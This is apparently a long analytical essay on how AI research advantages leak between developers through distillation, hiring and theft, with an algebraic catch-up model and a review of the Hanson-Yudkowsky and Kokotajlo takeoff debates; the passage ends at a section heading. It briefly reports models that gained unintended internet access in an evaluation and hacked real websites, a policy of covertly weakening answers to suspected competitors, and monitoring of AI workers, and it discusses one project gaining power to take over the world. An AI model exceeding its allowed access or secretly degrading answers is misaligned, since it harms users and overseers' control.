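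The three agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing it. Suppose 1% of requests come from distillers, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of honest requests. Out of 10,000 requests, it flags 90 from distillers and 99 from honest customers, so more than half of the altered answers go to honest customers. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making the product worse for legitimate customers. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies check the quality of the data they collect, so those companies might notice crude changes and discard the affected data.

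Anthropic also bans accounts and makes some users prove their identity, but the activity has continued. The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total, even though Anthropic had strengthened its detection in between. Since Fable 5.1, new customers of Claude's programming interface also can't change the earlier parts of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning. This restricts honest developers too, who sometimes want to make such changes, for example to shorten a long session.

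Safeguards built for other purposes can also hinder distillation. Zhipu gave up on distilling Fable because the model's protections against hacking misuse spoiled the answers. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which it thought were less well protected. One company's defences can therefore send a distiller to a competitor. To prevent this, every leading company would have to protect its models equally well, including those a generation old.

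Restricting who can use a model seems to be the best way to prevent distillation. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected customers. But a company that sells a model to few people earns less from it, and Lambert doubts that any leading developer will stop selling open access to its models through a programming interface. He thinks distillation is nearly impossible to prevent completely while such access exists, and that limits on chip sales would do far more to slow Chinese developers. A company can also keep its best model to itself, but it would lose even more revenue.

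None of these measures covers open-weight models, which are only months behind the frontier. Anyone who downloads one can read all of its reasoning and probabilities, so Hinton and his colleagues' original method works on it. Developers increasingly use a version in which the student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores each word. Lambert suspects that open models may be easier to learn from. If one rival distils a closed model and publishes the result, the others can learn from that copy without querying the original.

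## Does automating research reduce the leaks?

People did most of the research behind the leaks described so far. As AI does more of it, departing employees will know fewer of a company's secrets, so hiring them should become less useful to rivals. But more of the secrets will be in files that a thief could copy, and rivals will have better research tools. How much rivals learn from products will depend on how long a leader can keep its best model to itself.

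### Workers that can't resign

A copy of Claude that does research inside Anthropic can't leave for a job at OpenAI, as a human researcher could. OpenAI could rent the released version, but it would have no memory of the first copy's work. A company can also read everything its AI workers write, cut them off from the internet and erase what they have learned once a project ends, which few human researchers would accept.

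Automation also lets a company share its secrets with fewer people. A small group could direct thousands of AI workers while everyone else moved to other projects. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI employee Kokotajlo (2025) predicted that when a company first builds AI as capable as people, only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff will know. He noted that automated research needs fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Google's Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that insiders revealed in 2018.

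By May 2026, Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." An employee who has lost track of their own work has less to tell a new employer.

But people still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust, and rivals want that knowledge most. If 20 people direct work that 200 used to do, each of them knows a larger part of it, so each person who leaves could take more to a competitor. Companies still compete for such people. According to SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), in one week of June 2026 Noam Shazeer joined OpenAI to lead its research on model design, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

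A released model could also leak a company's secrets if the company had trained it on records of its own research. Those records would be good training material for a model meant to do research, so developers have a reason to use them. They would then have to make sure that customers couldn't extract the secrets from the model.

### Research labour that runs on chips

A follower can hire away a leader's human researchers, but it can't take the chips that run the leader's AI researchers. If a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower, and both use a tenth of their chips to run AI researchers, the leader has ten times as many AI researchers. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expected that to change within a few years, so that companies with more compute could pull further ahead even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

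AI labour is already a large expense. OpenAI's median researcher used almost no AI in February 2026 and about $600 worth a day in late August, according to a company chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. At that rate, 250 working days of use comes to $150,000, more than 40% of a junior researcher's pay.

Followers can still rent or buy chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together hold less than half of the world's AI compute, though their share may grow much larger within a few years.

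With enough chips, a follower can also get around some secrets. In the earlier example, a company had five ideas, only one of which worked, and tested one a month, so a rival's secrecy delayed it by two months on average. If AI workers test all five at once, the company finds the answer in one month, as it would have without the secrecy. It uses up to five times as much compute but loses no time. Ideas that only work at scale are the exception, because few companies would have enough compute to run five large experiments at once.

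### The research log as a target

To supervise its AI workers, a company has to keep records of what they do. Anthropic uses older Claude models to check much of its internal AI use, and staff read about 50 of the most worrying transcripts a week, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company also plans to gather logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees. This would make it harder for an employee to copy files unnoticed, but it would also mean that one successful break-in could expose the history of the company's research.

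Such logs would include the failed experiments, the settings of each run and the reasons for restarting it, most of which papers leave out and departing employees forget. They would also be easy to move. If 1,000 AI workers each wrote a million tokens a day, they would produce about 1.5 terabytes of text in a year, which would take a little over three hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. No person could read that much, but a thief's models could search it, and the thief might even train a model on it. Reading one logbook, such as Meta's for OPT-175B, doesn't replace experience, but a model trained on thousands of them might acquire something close to it.

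Nobody has reported a theft of this kind. A company could reduce the risk by deleting its logs early, but then it couldn't investigate problems it discovers late. Anthropic had to investigate such a problem after its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Mowshowitz notes that the company found out only when it went back over old runs. An AI worker with the same access and a copy of the company's code could leak research without a thief, although there is no sign that this happened.

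### From GPT-6 to GPT-9

In *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes*, Whitfill questions whether a company can protect its lead by using each of its models to train the next. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. If each of those models cost $20 billion to develop, the follower would save $40 billion, minus what it paid for access to GPT-8.

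The saving doesn't by itself put the follower ahead, because OpenAI also has GPT-8 and had it first. Suppose OpenAI finishes GPT-8 in January, releases it in April and finishes GPT-9 in October, nine months after GPT-8. A follower with equal chips and skill that starts in April would also need nine months, so it would finish the following January. To finish before OpenAI, it would have to do the same work in less than six months.

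A follower also couldn't learn how OpenAI had trained GPT-8 by asking the model, unless OpenAI had put that information in its training data. GPT-8 would have to rediscover the methods, which takes experiments and therefore chips. So the example makes a good case that followers can avoid much of a leader's past spending, but a weaker case that they would overtake the leader.

Whitfill asked how OpenAI could stop GPT-8 from helping competitors, and the replies contained two suggestions. OpenAI could keep GPT-8 for its own research and sell something else, such as a weaker general model, a very capable model for a narrow task, or products that GPT-8 had made. It could also limit how much outsiders use GPT-8, since a research programme run by AI may need a huge number of copies.

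Usage limits would be hard to set. At the rate OpenAI's researchers were using agents in August, a rival with 1,000 researchers would need about 3,100 agent-workdays each day. An ordinary software company of the same size might want as many, so a limit low enough to stop the rival would turn away good customers. The rival could also spread its requests over many accounts, as Anthropic says distillers have done.

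Keeping the model in-house works better, but another reply pointed out that someone could steal the weights. Anthropic considered this possibility in June 2026, when it assessed the risk that its restricted model Mythos 5 might help someone develop biological weapons. It thought a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting those abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, but it did not think such states were making this a priority. Stolen weights would also include the model's research skills.

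A follower may not need the leader's model. The Progress Index puts Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, counting from 1 September, the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. If the index is right, any developer with enough chips can now run a model roughly as good as Fable 5.1, with nobody monitoring its use. In March, Anthropic's researchers were already reporting large gains in output with Mythos Preview, an earlier and weaker model. Benchmarks may overstate Kimi's abilities, but followers clearly have their own models that are useful for AI research.

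### Refusing to help competitors

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it tried to sell the model widely without letting competitors use it for their research. It disclosed in the model's system card that Fable would weaken its answers to requests about developing frontier language models, without telling users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the original wording, which lists three methods: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal calculations and making small changes to its weights. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

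Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic also seemed worried that rivals, especially in China, would use Claude to build competing models. Both motives lead to the same restriction, so we can't tell from the policy which mattered more.

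Researchers objected within hours. Lambert called the secrecy appalling, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, increasing the imbalance of power. The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

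In Anthropic's apps, an older model now answers the blocked requests, and the user gets a notice. This is fairer to honest customers but probably protects Anthropic less, because a competitor who sees the notice can reword the request or split it into harmless-looking parts. At launch the older model was Claude Opus 4.8, which was less than two weeks old and very capable. A competitor could also have used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about the same as Fable on the Epoch index.

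The restriction is narrow, too. Anthropic's examples are systems for pretraining, software for training on many chips at once and the design of AI chips. They don't include writing practice tasks or filtering data, which Anthropic says Chinese companies have used Claude for. Blocking every request that could help a competitor would block a lot of ordinary programming.

The policy also damaged Anthropic's standing with researchers. Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field, and that the episode had united people who build open models. Some may now work harder on alternatives that no company can restrict.

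### What it costs to hold a model back

Ball, quoted by Willison, points out that a developer earns back much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins fall, so every week of delay hurts. A company that earns less can also run fewer AI researchers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If a three-month delay in releasing models pushed all of Anthropic's growth back by three months, its revenue at any given time would be about 44% lower. That is an extreme case, since older models would still attract new customers.

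Investors could cover part of the gap. They put $40 billion into OpenAI in a single round in 2025, and a company that could show them a remarkable internal model might raise more. It might also use the model to make money directly, for example by trading on financial markets. But investors usually want to see users and revenue, and Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public shortly before it launched Fable. Popular products also help a company recruit, though recruiting will matter less if AI does most of the work.

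A company with a large lead loses less by holding back its best model, because its second-best may still be the best one on sale. The general public waited 105 days longer than Anthropic's staff for a model comparable to Mythos Preview, near the low end of the three to nine months that Kokotajlo guessed was typical in 2025. Safety caused at least some of the delay, because Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview after seeing how much its abilities had grown. OpenAI's delays may be shorter. Willison guesses that OpenAI's staff got access to GPT-6 Astra in late July, when their spending on AI rose sharply. The model was public by early September.

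In August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", a model it may never release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

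Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But Anthropic also tests whether models can find the causes of problems that its researchers have already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which makes that model look worse. Even so, an internal model can be much better at AI research than its general score suggests, and a follower that tracked only public benchmarks wouldn't notice.

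### Are the leaders pulling away?

If automated research mainly helps the leading companies, they should be improving faster while followers fall behind. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, thought he saw this in June 2026. He reasoned that even limited self-improvement should let a company release products and models more often, and only Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be doing so. SwiftAlerts, a small website, checked his claim by counting major releases.

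| Developer | Releases from January 2023 to June 2026 | Releases in the last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 |
| Google | 8 | 4 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 |

By this count, Anthropic's annual rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled. SwiftAlerts concluded that the pattern Mollick described was real, but that more money, better management or a decision to release more often could also explain it.

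The pattern itself is doubtful. Google was only one release behind OpenAI, and SwiftAlerts warns that the totals change a little with the definition of a major release. Meta's count of zero is wrong if Muse Spark, released in April 2026, counts as a major release. The table also omits Moonshot, one of the closest followers, which released Kimi K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro within about 11 months.

Release pace is a poor measure of private compounding, because a company that kept its best models for itself would seem to slow down. Companies can also release more often by making each update smaller, and Segreto argues in *The Release Clock* that this one-time change partly explains the recent increase. Governments affect the timing too. Mollick mentions in One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* that government action had temporarily stopped access to both Claude Fable and GPT-5.6.

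Test scores are better evidence, and Anthropic's rose unusually fast in early 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found a gain of about eight points on its own version of the Epoch index in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. But Anthropic doesn't think AI caused the jump, and in June it still saw no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. Earlier in the year, *My picture of the present in AI* put the overall speed-up from AI at only about 1.2 times. The leaders may have been pulling away then, but automated research was probably not the main reason.

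The months since then are more informative, because they include the doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR found. If the leaders were keeping most of the benefit, the followers' lag should have started to grow. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, had already said by April that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening, but export controls on chips could explain that. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag in December does not suggest that the lag is growing, although it excludes anything the leaders have not released.

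## Does a lead grow or shrink as progress speeds up?

Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on how fast research gains leak compared with how fast the leader makes new ones. If research speeds up at every company, a follower needs less time to reach the leader's present level, even if the leader still has just as many secrets. If research speeds up only at the leader, the follower's delay can stay about the same while the gap in ability widens.

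### Do improvements stay where they start?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts that Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself until it was far ahead of everything else. He called this "foom", and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as expecting it to take weeks or hours, not years or decades. Hanson thought AI might make the whole economy grow much faster, but he expected improvements to spread and no single project to get far ahead.

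Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help it build better tools. In an extreme form of private compounding, UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would make such a plan believable. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. But it never became radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

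Hanson also thought that information had come to leak more easily over time. When the ancestors of humans developed better brains, chimpanzees couldn't copy the change, because useful genes hardly ever pass between species. Farming and industry spread more evenly because people could imitate one another. He asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from spreading to other AIs in the same way.

Yudkowsky answered that AIs with different designs can't easily use each other's knowledge. If two such AIs saw an apple for the first time, each would store what it learned in its own form. AI researchers in 2008 had each new program learn everything again from examples, rather than buying ready-made knowledge to plug into it. An AI that improved its own code would find it just as hard to sell the change to an AI built differently, so the improvement and any further ones it made possible would stay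 with the first AI.

Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, in 1942, each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 others to split, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. At 0.9994, it would have died out. An AI might likewise take off once each improvement led to slightly more than one other. The comparison explains why growth could be sudden, but not why it would stay in one place. For that, Yudkowsky relied mainly on the argument that different AIs would have incompatible designs.

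Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many designs and then settle on a few standards, which let companies share improvements. By the end of the debate he thought the real disagreement was over how much an AI's ability depends on a few deep insights into its architecture rather than a mass of accumulated content. A single project would have the advantage if insights mattered more, and a community that pooled its content would have it otherwise. Hanson thought a takeover would need far more than the roughly millionfold gain from 20 insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness.

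Hanson has so far been closer to the truth on compatibility. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, so a method that improves one will often improve another. A model can also learn from text that another model wrote, as Alibaba's Qwen models did from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The barrier Yudkowsky described still exists between models' weights, since no developer can move a single skill from Claude's weights to Gemini's.

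Hanson was less accurate about how developers would build AI. He dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, which is roughly how developers train language models. But much of that data is human writing, which fits his claim that AI would have to inherit a large part of what people already knew. Yudkowsky greatly underestimated the importance of compute, according to a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Compute does help a single project get ahead, because chips don't leak to competitors as ideas can, but Yudkowsky gave a different reason.

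### Kokotajlo's case for hoarding

The later argument was about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected takeoff to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Others inferred that no project could dominate, because progress would be gradual and many companies would share in it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's estimate of the speed but did not accept that conclusion. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

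His argument starts from military history. Since the Industrial Revolution, he thought, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could several times have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, he reasoned, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough. (Whether a company with better software would have that kind of power is a separate question.)

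Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain why a leading project doesn't have to out-invent the rest of the world combined to extend its lead. Every project can use all public ideas, plus any it has hoarded. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 100, and each of 20 rivals has hoarded 50. The rivals have hoarded 1,000 ideas between them, but each can use only 1,050 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100. If a project with more ideas also finds new ones faster, the leader's hoard will grow fastest.

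Kokotajlo then argued that the leader could keep its secrets for long enough. He expected leaks and spying to speed up only a little, because people, companies and the internet would be much the same as before. He thought one AI project would leak far less than a whole economy such as England's, which had failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country. He also argued that the leader wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors and parent companies were already paying for years of losses. DeepMind, for example, was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

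Participants in Hanson's 2008 debate disagreed about this last point. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, imagined a company that alone knew how to make cheap digital copies of human minds. He argued that it should use the copies for research before selling the technology, because a sale would end its monopoly. Hanson answered that a company that keeps a product for itself gives up whatever others would have paid for it. James Miller, another guest, pointed out that a rival could borrow the money to catch up if lenders expected it to make a profit. Today's leading companies avoid part of this dilemma by selling access to a model while keeping the training method secret, although customers can still distil the model.

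One of Kokotajlo's figures overstates the leader's advantage. He imagined a project that starts a year ahead and loses half its lead to leaks, sales and spies. He equated the remaining six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months equals five to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast for that lead to reach his 30-year mark.

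### A lead in ideas is not a lead in time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explained a bigger mistake that he had found himself. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone discovers ideas ten times as fast, a company needs ten times as many secrets to stay the same number of months ahead.

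Suppose two companies each get 90 new ideas a year from public sources. The leader finds another ten itself, the follower finds eight, and the leader is already 30 ideas ahead. The follower gains 98 ideas a year, so it will take a little under four months to reach where the leader is now. Now suppose both public and private discovery become ten times as fast. After a year, the leader is 50 ideas ahead, but the follower is gaining 980 ideas a year and needs only about 19 days to cover that gap. To still be almost four months ahead, the leader would need a lead of about 300 ideas.

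Kokotajlo compared the companies to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If every company hoards all its ideas, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car still reaches every point three seconds after the first. He then supposed that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, which is like a strong wind that provides 90% of the first car's acceleration and pushes both cars equally. In that case, the distance grows slightly, while the delay shrinks a lot.

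The two cases differ in when the follower speeds up. Without the wind, the second car gains speed only when it reaches the part of the ramp where the first car sped up, so the delay doesn't change. The wind hits both cars at the same moment. In AI, a model that a company uses only for its own research speeds up that company alone. A published method or a model that the company sells can speed up everyone.

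The 90% was only an example, and nobody has measured the real share. Greater secrecy about training has probably lowered it since 2021, but the models on sale have also become far more useful for research.

Kokotajlo concluded that public progress would make a lead very hard to keep. If the leader produced only a small fraction of all progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the 20th century. He still thought a single company could gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, but he gave no calculation for that figure. He also said he was confused, because his model seemed to conflict with history, in which power has often changed hands quickly.

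One reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". In the example with 980 ideas a year, the leader's advantage in time fell from almost four months to 19 days, but its secrets increased from 30 to 50. If secrets bring power, the leader became slightly stronger. Even so, Kokotajlo's original argument fails, because it assumed that companies would still have leads of a few years, which are fairly common at today's pace, when progress was much faster. The same secrets would by then give a much shorter lead.

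### Leaks at human speed

Another reader thought the original argument could still partly hold, because leaks and spying depend on people and so might not speed up as much as research does. Hoarding would then get easier as research got faster. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive lead more likely than in earlier periods of fast growth, but he didn't know whether the effect would be strong enough to stop leads from shrinking.

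The same disagreement has come up over countries. Davidson (2025) argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that economic growth may keep getting faster once AI can do everything people can. A country that started ahead would then pull further ahead, and could end up producing more than 99% of world output. One objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that other countries might keep up by copying the leader's technology. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version replied that leaking, spying and copying happen at an ordinary human pace. The commenter thought a head start of years would definitely be enough, and months might be, provided other countries didn't attack or impose a very strong embargo.

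How quickly research gains leak between AI companies depends on how they leak. Distillation and file copying are limited mostly by computer speed, while hiring a researcher still takes weeks or months. Leaks will therefore probably speed up, but by less than research does.

### A simple model of leaks

A short algebraic model can show how much this matters. Its numbers are this reference's own illustration, not estimates. The economists Nelson and Phelps proposed the same kind of model in 1966 to explain how countries catch up with a technological leader, and *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) gives it in nearly the form used here.

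Let L be the leader's stock of ideas and F the follower's. The leader's stock grows at a rate r_L. The follower's grows at a rate r_F through its own research, and leaks add k times the gap between the two. The changes per year are

dL/dt = r_L × L

dF/dt = r_F × F + k × (L − F)

With k = 1, leaks alone would close 63% of a fixed gap in a year. A growth rate of 1 multiplies a stock by about 2.7 in a year, and a rate of 3.5 by about 33.

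To see where the follower ends up, let s be its share of the leader's stock, F/L. The share grows at the follower's growth rate minus the leader's, which works out as

ds/dt = k − (k + r_L − r_F) × s

The share stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, so it settles at

s = k / (k + r_L − r_F)

The lag is the time T since the leader's stock was as large as the follower's is now. At that time the leader had L × e^(−r_L × T), so e^(−r_L × T) = s. Taking logarithms gives

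T = ln(1 + (r_L − r_F)/k) / r_L

With k = 1, r_F = 0.5 and r_L = 1, the follower's stock settles at 1/1.5, or two-thirds, of the leader's, and its lag is ln(1.5), or 0.41 years. If automated research raises the leader's rate, r_L, to 3.5 and nothing else changes, the follower's stock settles at a quarter of the leader's, but its lag is ln(4)/3.5, or 0.40 years. The follower is just under five months behind in both cases, though in that time the leader's stock grows by half at the old rate and quadruples at the new one.

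The result changes if other things speed up as well.

| What becomes 3.5 times as fast | r_L | r_F | k | Follower's share of leader's stock | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% | 4.9 months |
| The leader's research | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 25% | 4.8 months |
| Both companies' research | 3.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 36% | 3.5 months |
| Both companies' research and the leaks | 3.5 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 67% | 1.4 months |

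In the bottom row, everything, including leaks, happens 3.5 times as fast, so the follower keeps its share and the lag shrinks in proportion. This proportional drop in the lag roughly matches Kokotajlo's correction. If leaks stay at human speed, as in the third row, the lag still shrinks, but the follower's share falls by almost half.

The lags in the first two rows are close partly because of the particular numbers used. At a leader's rate of 2 the lag would be 5.5 months, and at 7 it would be 3.5 months. Looking only at the lag would miss most of the change, because as the leader's rate rises from 1 to 7, the leader's stock goes from 1.5 times the follower's to 7.5 times.

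Without leaks, k is zero and the follower's share keeps falling for as long as the leader's rate is higher. The lag then grows by 1 − r_F/r_L years every year, which is six months a year when the leader's rate is 1 and just over ten months a year when it is 3.5. If two companies started level, the follower's stock would be about 0.25% of the leader's after two years at the faster rate. If both companies grew at the same rate and nothing leaked, the lag would stay fixed, like the delay between Kokotajlo's two cars.

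### What a steady or falling lag can hide

The lag can fall just after the leader speeds up. Suppose the leader's rate jumps from 1 to 3.5 overnight, with the follower's own research and the leak rate unchanged. The lag drops from 4.9 months to 3.2 over roughly the next three months. The leader has many more ideas to leak, and they help the follower advance quickly through levels that the leader reached at its old, slower pace. The lag then climbs, reaching about 4.7 months one year after the jump. The follower's share falls the whole time, from 67% to 26%.

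Moonshot's lag was only 93 days in December 2026, but the gap could still have been growing, because the leaders' research had recently sped up. The short lag could also mean that Moonshot was getting better. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would have to track the lag for longer or find out how fast each company was improving.

The size of the gap depends on the lag, T, and the leader's growth rate, r_L, so it can be calculated without knowing the leak rate. The leader's stock is e^(r_L × T) times the follower's, because that is how much the leader has grown in the time T. If the leader's methods become six times as compute-efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's figure for the field, a four-month lag means they are 1.8 times as efficient as the follower's. If the growth rate doubled, efficiency would rise 36-fold a year, and the same lag would mean a factor of 3.3.

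Something similar has happened between countries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) found that over 200 years, the delay between rich and poor countries adopting a new technology shrank. But the gap in how intensively they use each technology widened, and it is larger for recent inventions than for old ones. The parallel is loose, since a country can know all about a technology and be too poor to use much of it, though a company that has the leader's methods but not its chips is in a similar position.

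### Where the model could fail

The model assumes that each company's research grows at a steady rate, although ideas usually get harder to find. The leader would normally reach the harder ideas first, so its growth would slow while the follower was still picking up easier ones, and the follower's share would rise. A breakthrough that opened up new easy ideas would have the opposite effect if the leader kept it secret. The model also treats all ideas as equally valuable, so it can't represent a single leak that gives away a breakthrough.

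The example also assumes that the follower can use a leaked idea immediately. In practice, a company may have to train a new model first, which Epoch AI supposed would take three months. A fixed delay in using leaks lengthens the lag by the same amount, so the lag in the example would rise from about 4.8 months to 7.8 at either growth rate. The follower's share would fall from 67% to 52% at the slower rate and from 25% to 10% at the faster rate, which is a much larger drop proportionally.

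The most doubtful assumption is that leaks get bigger as the follower falls further behind. A company that is far behind may not understand what it hears, or may lack the tools to use it. Benhabib and Spiegel describe a version of the model that allows for this by making leaks depend on the follower's own stock as well:

dF/dt = r_F × F + k × F × (1 − F/L)

Leaks can now add at most k to the follower's growth rate, however far ahead the leader is. With k = 1 and r_F = 0.5, the follower can grow at a rate of at most 1.5. If the leader grows at a rate of 1, the follower can keep up, and settles at half the leader's stock. If the leader speeds up but stays below 1.5, the follower settles at a smaller fraction. If the leader grows at 3.5, the follower loses ground for good, and its lag eventually lengthens by almost seven months every year.

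Benhabib and Spiegel tested both versions on the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the one with a threshold fit the data better. They used schooling to measure a country's ability to learn from the leader, the United States. By their estimate, 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up, and 22 of those fell further behind. They say this is not a formal test, since the threshold came from the same data. By 1995 only four countries were still below the threshold.

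AI companies differ from countries in many ways, but a threshold would fit Cohen and Levinthal's argument that firms need to do their own research to make use of other people's. The best Chinese developers seem to have been above any such threshold so far, because their lag has not grown year after year. They could drop below it if automation sped up the leaders' research enough.

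## Could a lead that does not leak give one developer lasting dominance?

If automated research pushed every follower below such a threshold, one developer's gains would stop reaching anyone else. People often say that the winner of the AI race would then take all, but they can mean three things. The developer could dominate the market and sell most of the AI the world uses. It could keep a lasting lead in capability, with better models than anyone else for years. Or it could gain a decisive strategic advantage and become able to take over the world.

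A company can have one of these without the others. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro became the best public model in November 2025, ChatGPT still had more users. A company that kept its best model for its own research would lead in capability without selling that model. A company could also have the best model and the most customers without having an army.

### Selling most of the world's AI

A developer pays for research and training once, however many customers it serves, and copying the finished model costs almost nothing. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $1 per million tokens to run, and customers want a thousand trillion tokens in all. A single seller's average cost is $2 per million tokens. If two developers each spend $1 billion and split the customers evenly, each has an average cost of $3, so a company that had the whole market could undercut both. Economists call such a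 market a natural monopoly.

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they added that the same model can serve many industries, which spreads its cost further. They thought the market could tip towards one company, and they worried about companies that own several stages of the business, such as chips, cloud computing and models. User data could also strengthen the leader, because more customers give it more examples to learn from.

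Now suppose a rival can build an equally good model six months later for $100 million, because it has learned from the leader's papers, former staff and outputs. With half the customers, its average cost is only $1.20 per million tokens. Because the leader has already spent its billion, it will keep selling at any price above $1, so competition pushes the price down towards that level. The leader therefore has to earn back most of its billion in the first six months.

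Prices have mostly fallen as they would if competitors could catch up at low cost. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. DeepSeek launched R1 at $2.19 per million output tokens, when OpenAI was charging $60 for o1. OpenAI cut the price of its later o3 by 80% in June 2025, and that November Anthropic priced Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of what it had charged for Opus 4.1. Better chips and methods would have lowered prices even without rivals, but a monopolist would have had less reason to pass on the savings.

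Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. By these estimates, the market leader changed within two years, but the three companies together had nearly 90% of the market in 2025. Consumers seem to switch less. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, when several rivals already had equally good models.

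So far, a few companies seem to share the market, and none controls it. If the leader's gains stopped leaking, followers would have to spend closer to the full $1 billion, and a natural monopoly would be much more likely. User data alone probably wouldn't produce one, since Moonshot has far fewer users than OpenAI and is still only months behind.

### Staying ahead for years

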